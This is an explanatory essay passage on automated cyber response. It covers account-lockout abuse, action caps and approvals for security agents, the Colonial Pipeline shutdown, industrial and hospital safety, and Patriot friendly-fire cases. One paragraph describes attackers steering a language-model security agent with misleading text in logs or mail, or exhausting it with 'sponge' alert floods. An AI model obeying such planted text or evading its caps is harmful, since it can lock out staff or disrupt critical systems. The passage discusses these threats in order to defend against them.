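Attackers can lock accounts quickly by automating sign-in attempts. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute for Storm-0940, which reached more than 2,250 organizations' Microsoft environments. That group wanted access rather than lockouts, but an attacker could send wrong passwords to a single company at the same rate. If ten wrong passwords lock an account, the attacker could lock 290 accounts a minute, or all 5,000 employees' accounts in just over 17 minutes. Even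 if accounts unlocked automatically after 15 minutes, the attacker could keep 4,350 of them locked by returning to them.

A predictable response is easy to exploit because the attacker can test it first. By guessing passwords on one account, an attacker can learn that ten wrong guesses lock it, then lock out everyone in the payroll department on payday. An intruder who already has a foothold could similarly get laptops isolated by running a well-known password-stealing program on each one the business needs that day.

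It is better to reserve disruptive responses for evidence that is hard to fake than to make the response random, which would frustrate the attacker but also make the response hard to test. The company could slow down failed sign-ins, which anyone on the internet can produce, and disable an account only after a successful sign-in followed by unusual access to payroll files, which requires a working password.

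A language-model agent's responses are harder to predict, but an attacker may be able to steer them with misleading text in logs or mail. The Five Eyes guidance also describes "sponge" attacks, which use up an agent's computing power or its allowance of tool calls. An attacker could flood a security agent with trivial alerts and start the real intrusion while the agent was busy. Reserving some capacity for severe alerts would help, unless the attacker could easily fake those too.

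Limiting the number and rate of automated responses helps when an attacker provokes them deliberately, because the attacker depends on repetition. If the software may lock only 20 accounts an hour before it pages someone, the attacker can cause only 20 lockouts in the first hour instead of 5,000. The software should keep slowing sign-ins to the other accounts, which still need protection from password guessing. The attacker may also use the 20 lockouts on the people who work in the SOC, so they need well-protected emergency accounts that the rule can't lock.

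### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Most protections against a takeover do little against an attacker who provokes the agent into responding, because that attacker doesn't need the agent's credentials. The protections are still worth having, and several add almost no delay during an incident.

| Safeguard | Effect after a takeover | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each workflow | A thief with the phishing agent's credentials can't isolate laptops | Almost none, unless one agent has to hand work to another |
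| Credentials that expire within minutes | A stolen credential soon stops working | A moment at each renewal, but the agent can't act if the service that issues credentials is down |
| Two people for mass actions | One stolen administrator account is not enough | The time it takes to reach both people |
| A hard cap outside the agent | The attacker can affect only a limited number of machines | None below the cap, and the approval delay above it |
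| No access to destructive commands | The attacker can't wipe machines or delete backups through the agent | A person has to order each wipe, which is seldom urgent once the machine is isolated |

The Five Eyes guidance recommends giving every agent its own identity and keys, and refusing any key that isn't in a central register. It warns that attackers can steal keys that several agents share or that organizations never change. With separate identities, the SOC can also cut off one compromised agent without stopping the others.

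Short-lived credentials offer less protection than they appear to, because fifteen minutes may be enough to send thousands of commands, and an attacker who controls the agent's server can request new credentials. The system should also check the agent's permission at every action. In another of the guidance's examples, an attacker compromises one component of a customer-support agent. The agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked earlier, which lets the attacker reach functions that should have required a new check.

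CISA recommends an Intune feature that requires approval from a second administrative account. The second approval adds nothing if one administrator has both accounts or an attacker has stolen both. Likewise, if an agent proposes a mass action and one person approves it, an attacker who controls the agent has only one person left to deceive. Mass actions should therefore require approval from two people in addition to the agent, each signing in with phishing-resistant authentication. Whether this would have protected Stryker's laptops depends on how many administrator accounts the attackers controlled.

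It is reasonable for the agent to wait for two people's approval before wiping 1,000 laptops. But the same wait could be disastrous when ransomware is encrypting 50 laptops, so the agent should be able to isolate some of them without approval.

Removing an agent's wipe command isn't enough if the agent can still run any script on a laptop, because a script can erase the disk. The Kaseya attackers needed only the ability to install software. An isolation agent should be allowed only to isolate and release computers, and perhaps to run a few prewritten scripts that collect evidence. Analysts would then have to run any unusual script themselves, which would slow some investigations.

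### How a cap limits both errors and takeovers

Suppose a tool may act on at most c machines in each hourly period, a wrong action does at most w of harm, and someone stops the tool within T periods. The total loss is then at most

c × T × w

The formula gives the same maximum loss whether a faulty detection rule or a thief with the agent's credentials causes the wrong actions. If the tool may isolate 20 laptops an hour, each isolation costs $500, and someone stops it within three hours, the loss is at most $30,000. Without a cap, either one could isolate all 5,000 laptops, at a cost of $2.5 million. At 20 machines an hour, wiping 40,000 laptops would take 83 days.

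An attacker will usually cause a loss closer to the maximum than an honest error would, because the attacker can choose the 60 laptops the business needs most, while a faulty rule isolates whichever laptops match it. If those 60 cost $4,000 each to isolate, the loss is $240,000. The company should therefore base w on the most expensive target the tool is allowed to isolate, and exclude servers or give them a much lower cap.

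A cap enforced on the management server won't stop an attacker who controls that server, so a separate system should count the actions and block any above the cap, using credentials that neither the agent nor the management server holds. CISA's advice on second approvals also covers changes to roles, scripts and configurations. Without a second approval for those changes, an attacker with one administrator account might raise the cap and then send the commands.

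Caps cost money in a real outbreak. If ransomware reaches 50 laptops and the agent may isolate only 20, the other 30 wait for approval. At $20,000 per laptop, as in the earlier example, the delay costs $600,000. The cap saves $2.47 million each time it stops a mass isolation, so it saves more than it costs if mass isolations by mistake or by an attacker happen at least a quarter as often as outbreaks of that size, though they may well be rarer than that.

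A higher cap largely solves this problem. At 50 laptops an hour, the agent could contain the whole outbreak at once, and a takeover that lasted three one-hour periods would cost $75,000, only 3% of the loss without a cap. A cap that high would be a mistake for wiping. If each wipe destroys $5,000 of work, 150 wipes would cost $750,000. Since a wipe can usually wait for a person, the agent's cap on wiping should be zero.

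## Colonial Pipeline and automated response in industrial systems

A cap on the number of machines an agent may isolate gives little protection when a single action can stop a fuel pipeline. In May 2021, one order from a supervisor at Colonial Pipeline halted a system that carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Ransomware had infected the company's business computers, and nobody knew whether it had also reached the operational technology (OT) that ran the pipeline.

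### The shutdown of May 7, 2021

Colonial's chief executive described the morning of the shutdown to Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021). Just before 5 a.m., an employee found a ransom note on a system in the office network and told the operations supervisor at the control center, who ordered the whole pipeline shut down. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles were down. The supervisor didn't need permission from an executive, because everyone at Colonial may stop work if they believe the safety of its systems is at risk.

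According to Blount, Colonial shut down the pipeline to keep the malware out of the OT network, if it wasn't there already. The company didn't know where the attack had started or how far it had spread.

The pipeline normally moves about 100 million gallons a day. It began returning to service on the evening of May 12, more than five days after the shutdown. At a Senate hearing that June, a senator said nearly 16,000 gas stations had been without fuel (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Panic buying made the shortage worse. Blount told the senators that people had filled garbage bags with gasoline and fought in line at the pumps, and that the main worry on the first day was fuel for ambulances and other emergency services.

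Stopping the pipeline took 15 minutes, but restarting it was much harder. Colonial kept the line under pressure to restart sooner, which meant sending workers to read gauges by hand. Staff also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line because they couldn't rule out a physical attack. Staff ran small sections manually, but the operations team judged that repairing the office systems it needed would be quicker than running the whole pipeline that way. The day after the attack, Colonial paid a $4.4 million ransom for a decryption tool, which Blount said worked imperfectly.

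By the time of the hearing, investigators from Mandiant had found no evidence that the attackers had entered the OT network.

### Whether software should have made the decision

Blount told the Senate committee that even a 1% chance of a compromised OT system justified shutting down the pipeline. On average, a shutdown at those odds is worthwhile only if leaving a compromised pipeline running would do more than 99 times as much harm as stopping a healthy one. That ratio isn't absurd, since a ruptured fuel line can kill people. But a long fuel shortage can also kill people if ambulances stop running. Blount also had an interest in defending the decision.

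The supervisor's order was still reasonable. Colonial had no quick way to find out how far the attackers had got, and finding out probably took days, according to testimony before the Senate committee. Colonial could also stop the pipeline without damaging it.

Software that stopped the pipeline whenever ransomware appeared in the office network would have made the same decision, at most about an hour sooner. That hour would probably have made little difference, because the attackers had already had time to try attacking the pipeline itself if they had wanted to. The committee's chairman said they had stolen nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours before they locked the systems.

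Such a rule would also apply to every later ransom note, including a fake one, so anyone who could put a convincing note on an office computer could cut off much of the East Coast's fuel. A supervisor can check whether the control-room displays look normal and ask an engineer whether disconnecting the office network would be enough. Human judgment didn't prevent what may have been an unnecessary shutdown in this case, but the company can still decide differently next time.

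Nobody could have tested the rule on past cases either, because the whole pipeline had stopped only once before, for a couple of hours at the start of 2000, when people feared that computers would mishandle the date. Software should not have had the authority to stop the pipeline when the only evidence was a ransom note and Colonial had no record of when an automated shutdown would be safe.

### Why industrial systems need different responses

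NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Special Publication 800-82, Revision 3, 2023) calls any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Several ordinary response actions can impair safety in a plant.

Some processes can't stop safely at an arbitrary moment. A chemical reactor may need cooling long after its feed stops, and glass can solidify in a furnace that loses heat. According to NIST, companies must often schedule OT outages days or weeks ahead, and rebooting a component, a routine fix in an office, is usually not acceptable.

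It can also be dangerous when operators can't monitor a process that is still running. NIST describes how the failure of a microwave link used to monitor a power grid could lead to a large generator going offline. The resulting imbalance could cascade into blackouts that affect refineries, water treatment and pipelines. A security tool that blocked the link by mistake could start the same chain of failures.

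Industrial equipment often stays in use for 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office computers. Older devices may not have enough memory for security software, and a supplier may withdraw support if the customer installs it. A network scan that barely affects a new laptop can crash an old controller. If the controller is at a remote pumping station, someone may have to drive there to restart it.

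### An operator workstation at a chemical plant

Suppose a plant runs a reaction that gives off heat. A controller adjusts the cooling water, and an operator watches the temperature on a workstation. The workstation sounds an alarm at 90°C, and a separate safety system shuts the reactor down at 110°C.

At 3 a.m., the plant's EDR software mistakes a maintenance program for malware and isolates the workstation. The controller keeps working with its last settings, so nothing happens at first. Then a cooling pump weakens and the temperature climbs 2°C a minute. Normally the operator would have ten minutes after the alarm to start the backup pump, but the alarm never reaches the isolated screen. If the SOC takes 12 minutes after the alarm to recognize the mistake and release the workstation, the safety system will already have shut the reactor down. The company loses the batch and perhaps two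 days of production.

| | Office laptop | Operator workstation |
|---|---|---|
| What isolation interrupts | One person's work | The operator's view of the reactor and ability to change its settings |
| What keeps running | Everyone else's work | The controller, with its last settings |
| Likely harm from a 12-minute mistake | 12 minutes of lost work | None if the process stays steady, a lost batch if it doesn't |
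| Who can approve at 3 a.m. | Perhaps nobody without being woken | The operator on shift |
| Sensible default | Isolate it, then ask | Give the operator another screen, then isolate it |

Staff can release either computer from isolation with the same command, but the two isolations may not be equally reversible, because the reactor's temperature may rise faster than staff can act.

A second workstation would remove most of the danger, provided the software didn't isolate both. It could easily do so, because control-room computers often run the same programs and would trigger the same false alert. The software should therefore be unable to isolate the last workstation still running.

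Waiting is also dangerous, because an intruder at the workstation might turn off the cooling. However, approval can be much quicker here than in an office, because a plant like this has an operator on duty all night. Colonial's control center likewise had a supervisor available before 5 a.m. In a conversation that might take two minutes, the SOC can explain the evidence of an attack and the operator can say whether the reactor is steady enough to change screens.

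### Binding rules and voluntary advice

The most direct advice on AI in these settings is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries published in December 2025. *Principles* says AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT, because they may be unreliable and can invent information. It also advises companies to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, and to make sure any process using AI can fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

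Isolating an operator's workstation takes control away from the operator, so a company should treat it with the same caution as active control. A vendor might argue that it isn't active control because it doesn't move a valve, but the operator still loses control.

Much of the advice depends on the difference between passive monitoring and active blocking. A passive monitor reads a copy of the plant's network traffic and raises alerts. CISA and its partners favor designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI system a permanent way back in, so the system can monitor the plant but can't interfere with it. A passive monitor's false alarms can still distract operators or lead them to stop a healthy process. An active blocker can also discard a legitimate command, such as one to open a cooling valve. Scanning falls between the two because it blocks nothing but sends traffic to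 devices that may fail when they receive it.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, has requirements relevant to automated response. Security measures should not harm a plant's essential functions, including protecting health, safety and the environment, unless a risk assessment supports the measure. For systems that need stronger protection, the series calls for an "island mode", in which the control system cuts all communication across its boundary while its essential functions continue.

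The CISA document is voluntary, and NIST's guide is only advisory for private companies. IEC 62443 is binding only when a contract or regulator requires it. Pipeline companies in the United States also have mandatory rules. Within weeks of the Colonial attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered them to report cyberattacks to CISA, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and check their defenses against its recommendations, according to a senator's summary at the Senate hearing. In 2022, the TSA also required them to separate their networks so that an attack on office systems wouldn't disrupt the pipeline. This separation makes a shutdown like Colonial's less likely to be necessary, but the requirement doesn't settle whether software may cut the connection between the networks without approval.

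### Automatic safety shutdowns

Industrial companies already let machines shut down dangerous processes without human approval. The chemical plant's safety system, known as a safety instrumented system, is an example. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the ordinary controls. NIST points out that people may be too slow or inconsistent for some control tasks. The lack of human approval for each action is therefore not enough reason to reject automated cyber response.

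These shutdowns are acceptable largely because engineers define a safe state beforehand. For the reactor, they might establish that closing the feed valve and opening an emergency cooling line will leave it safe whatever the operator was doing. Colonial's pipeline had a safe state only in a narrower sense, because stopping the flow protected the pipe but interrupted the supply of fuel that people depended on.

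The conditions for a shutdown are also narrow. The safety system acts on a temperature above 110°C, a physical measurement closely tied to the danger, whereas security software has to judge whether someone's behavior is malicious. To avoid false shutdowns, many plants use three sensors and shut down when at least two read high. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of reading falsely high, a single-sensor system would shut down wrongly 1% of the time, and a two-out-of-three system about 0.03% of the time. If each sensor also has a 1% chance of missing a real overheating, using three sensors cuts the chance that the system misses it from 1% to about 0.03%.

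Security alerts rarely allow such a calculation, because several tools may rely on the same log, which an intruder could falsify.

Independent assessors review the safety system, and staff test it regularly for as long as the plant runs. A common rating, safety integrity level 2, allows it to fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300 tests without a failure, as it would for an isolation agent. Engineers can also use failure records for each valve and sensor, which they can't do for a language model whose vendor replaces it twice a year.

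A false shutdown can still cost millions of dollars. Companies tolerate a few false shutdowns because the alternative may be an explosion, and because they know in some detail what the shutdown system will do.

### Cyber responses that could meet the same conditions

Cutting the link between the office and plant networks is the best candidate for automated response. The plant keeps running and operators can still use their screens, while an attacker on the office network loses the main route to the controllers. The table compares this with other responses.

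| Response | What keeps running | A narrow condition for it | Could software act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the link between office and plant | The plant, if it can manage without office systems | Several office servers start encrypting files at once | Yes, after realistic tests |
| End a supplier's remote session | The plant, unless the supplier is partway through a change | A connection outside the agreed maintenance hours | Usually |
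| Block a newly connected device | All existing equipment | The device isn't on the approved list | Yes, with a quick override for emergency replacements |
| Isolate an operator workstation | The controller, perhaps without anyone watching | Hard to define, because maintenance tools can resemble malware | Only if the operator has another working screen |
| Stop the process | Nothing | A security alert alone doesn't show that the process is in danger | No |

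A company has to prove that its plant can run without the office network. A ten-minute test of the separation doesn't show that the plant can run for a weekend without orders, delivery schedules or laboratory results from the office. Colonial needed some of its office systems to restart the pipeline, so cutting the link between the office and OT networks at 5 a.m. might have kept fuel moving for only a limited time. Even a few hours would have given its staff time to look for signs of the attackers in the OT network before deciding whether to shut down the pipeline.

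Disconnecting the networks also does not stop an intruder who has already crossed into the plant's network. After disconnecting, operators should check the plant's controllers, and a person should decide when to reconnect.

The software that cuts the link should be simple, like a safety system. Ordinary code can count the servers being encrypted and open a switch. A language-model agent, whose choices are harder to test, could recommend a cut in less obvious cases but shouldn't control the switch. Attackers may learn to provoke a cut, so the company should delegate the decision only if an unnecessary cut would be a nuisance rather than an emergency.

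### Hospitals

Hospitals have the same problem with less room for error, because a ventilator can't be safely shut off while a patient depends on it. An infusion pump that loses its network connection will usually keep delivering the drug, but nurses may stop receiving its alarms at their station. If software isolates the computer that displays heart monitor readings for a whole ward, staff have to watch each patient at the bedside until it is reconnected.

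Disconnecting systems as a precaution can do harm even where there is no infection. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, the UK's National Audit Office found disruption at about 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the organizations that run public hospitals and other health services. More than half of those trusts had no infected devices, but some of them had shut down email and other systems as a precaution.

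A hospital could let software isolate office laptops and separate the office network from medical devices, if ward staff had practiced working with bedside alarms and paper records. Before anyone isolates a device connected to a patient, a clinician should confirm that the patient will be safe without the device's network connection.

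## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and automated defense

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The soldiers who supervised the batteries had far less practice at judging their system's decisions than a plant operator or clinician who approves the isolation of equipment they work with every day.

A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot used similar logic at much lower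 altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly.

### A British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired.

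The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the board of inquiry's finding that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, which let them fire in self-defense without asking headquarters. But the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board wanted much narrower criteria based on the known threat from Iraq.

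The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted identification signal, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and couldn't see the wider air traffic. The board thought the missing equipment might also explain the missing codes, in which case one shortage weakened both the backup identification check and the crew's view of air traffic.

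The board said the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) gives less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any shot. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference on April 2 produced a false track that the software classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile but detected a Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant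 Nathan White.

Other accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays a US Central Command summary in which two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet for a missile. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the center ordered two launches. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a later study in which an operator approved the system's recommendation without independently checking the information. The accounts also don't seem to establish how long the crew had, although the second battery detected the supposed missile only seconds after the first.

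An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command decided against any discipline.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and training that taught crews to trust the software, were much better suited to a heavy missile attack.

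Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US batteries in the whole war, and two of them, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 flights, those two shootdowns are one in 20,500. As in the Defender example, an error rate that is tiny across harmless activity can be large among the software's actions.

Automatic fire may have been the right choice despite the 18% figure. Nine of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were correct. Under the threshold model, that rate makes firing at once the better choice if delaying a shot at a real missile would lead to more than a ninth as many deaths as a wrong shot, even if the approver never errs. A ballistic missile that hits a camp could kill dozens of people. The case for firing quickly at supposed anti-radiation missiles was weaker, since the only such engagement hit the Tornado and waiting would probably have prevented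 it.

The Army later made a similar distinction by type of target. According to Brookings, the Army's manual allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while they usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule would not have saved either aircraft in 2003, because the software had classified both as missiles.

### Supervising software that is usually right

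After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at watching a system that rarely needs correcting.

Patriot operators' attention fades when nothing unusual happens for hours. Because they no longer follow each aircraft themselves, they have to work out the situation before they can judge a sudden warning. They also lose the skill to intervene because they seldom practice it. Every uneventful shift gives them another reason to trust the software. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

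The Army made this worse after the 1991 Gulf War, when it reduced the training and experience of its crews. Drills rewarded crews for carrying out a routine correctly, not for questioning a doubtful track. Hawley had warned about such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so the explanation isn't only hindsight. But two shootdowns are too few to determine how much each cause contributed.

Upgraded software did not solve the problem. In a later operational test, Hawley's team again saw frequent friendly-fire errors like those of 2003. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the expected standard. After the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, the Navy's investigation also cited a lack of integrated training between the cruiser and its carrier group, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation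 Findings Released*.

For a SOC, this implies that human approval may get worse as the agent gets better. If an agent proposes 60 isolations a quarter and 1% are wrong, its approver sees a bad proposal about once every five months. A SOC can plant bad proposals to measure how well its approvers catch them, which would also give the approvers practice. Hawley recommends training on difficult cases, but cautions that it is hard to prepare people in simulators for the extreme situations in which their judgment matters most.

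### The USS Vincennes

People also misidentify aircraft, so it would be wrong to conclude that they should simply make these decisions themselves. On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing and recorded its civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship and identified it as an F-14 fighter.

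An operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft, and associated it with the airliner. But the Navy's inquiry found that the main failure was human. Under stress and expecting an attack, the crew misread information that contradicted that expectation. The captain authorized the shot about seven minutes after the airliner took off, so the crew seems to have had more time than either Patriot crew.

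Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, but people also made the reverse mistake. The Defense Science Board mentions a US pilot who fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

Software can sometimes catch such errors. Suppose an analyst orders a file server isolated because it seems to be encrypting files, but the backup log shows that a scheduled encrypted backup began a minute earlier. The response tool could show the analyst that entry before accepting the order. It should still let the analyst proceed, because an intruder might have started the backup job.

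### Phalanx and the Pentagon's directive

The crew of a warship has almost no time to approve each use of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that is the ship's last defense against incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 meters per second covers the last 3 kilometers in 10 seconds, and the gun needs part of that time to hit it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among systems that can select and engage targets, under defined conditions, without a person firing each shot.

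The crew instead decides beforehand when to switch on automatic mode, which directions the gun may fire in, and what speed and course make an object a target. They can also switch the gun to a safer mode before a friendly helicopter approaches. These limits work best where almost everything that meets the criteria is hostile. Few friendly objects fly fast and low straight at a warship, but Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a Tornado returning to base.

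Focusing only on the final decision to fire would miss these earlier choices. CNA (2018), a research organization that studies military operations, argues from battlefield experience that human control of the trigger is not enough to protect civilians.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets US military policy on such weapons. It treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In an operator-supervised system, a person must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role rather than the technology's sophistication.

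The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this does not mean a human must approve every shot. The Department of Defense's 2012 edition expressly allowed human-supervised systems to defend crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or numerous attacks, as long as the systems didn't select people as targets. The 2023 edition still allows these systems and exempts them from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons generally need.

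The 2023 edition still appeared to be current in early December 2026, three months after an update was due. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, had ordered the update within 90 days and a review every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urges the Pentagon to use the update to tighten its definitions, because people routinely confuse categories such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Buyers of security software are similarly confused about what "Level 4" means.

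### How far the comparison with a SOC holds

Air defense and automated containment have several problems in common.

| Shared problem | Patriot in 2003 | A company's isolation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | Between 10 seconds and a minute for the Tornado | Under a minute in the fastest intrusions, usually longer |
| Few real attacks | Nine ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition flights | Perhaps one real attack in 100 alerts |
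| Friendly targets | Coalition aircraft | The company's own computers |
| Fading skill | Crews rarely had to overrule the software | Analysts investigate fewer cases themselves |

The friendly targets differ somewhat in the two cases, because a correct Patriot shot destroys an enemy missile, while even a correct isolation interrupts an employee's work. A company therefore has a reason to keep all isolations short, including correct ones.

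Reversibility is the biggest difference. A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, but only for a short time. An analyst can release an isolated laptop after its user calls the help desk, so supervising the system without approving each action in advance is much more realistic for laptops than for missiles. It is less realistic for a reactor operator's workstation, where Hawley's warning applies almost fully.

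A company can also measure its error rate much more precisely. With two mistakes in 11 engagements, the 95% confidence interval for Patriot's error rate runs from about 2% to 52%. A company with the same error rate over 600 independent isolations could estimate it to within about three percentage points. The Army could have learned more from mistakes that didn't lead to a shot. *Blue On Blue*, a television investigation (Riggs, 2004), reported hundreds of false missile tracks on Patriot screens.

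The SOC's problem is harder in another respect, because attackers can test its defenses more easily. To find out what makes Phalanx fire, an enemy has to send something fast at a warship, but a criminal can buy a security product and test hundreds of versions of a malicious file against it at home. Fixed criteria that work well for Phalanx may therefore fail in a SOC, because attackers learn to avoid or trigger them.

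The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, but it doesn't govern a company's decision to disconnect its own laptop. Directive 3000.09 also excludes cyberspace capabilities. A company can reasonably accept that 5% of its laptop isolations will be wrong, a rate that would be appalling for missiles fired at aircraft. But the company may have no equivalent of the RAF's board of inquiry to examine its mistakes and publish the causes.

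### Lessons for automated containment

The Tornado case supports fitting detection rules to a particular network's threats and normal activity. If a company's engineers use a remote administration tool such as PsExec every night, a vendor's generic rule against it needs narrower conditions before it can isolate anything without approval.

Limits on targets should also not depend on the judgment they are meant to check. The Army's rule for aircraft fails if the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Similarly, a rule that protects servers fails if the agent decides which computers are servers, so the software that enforces the rule should use a separate inventory of servers.

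In the F/A-18 case, the second look failed partly because an order to get ready could also cause a launch. A paused response tool can fail in the same way. Suppose an engineer pauses automatic isolation during maintenance, but the software keeps adding computers to a queue. When the engineer clicks "resume", the tool might isolate 300 computers based on alerts that are hours old. The tool should discard the queue or show it to the engineer before isolating any computers.

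A company that suspends its agent after a mistake also needs another way to contain attacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Attackers are unlikely to stop while a company reviews its agent, so the company should have analysts on duty day and night before it withdraws the agent's authority.
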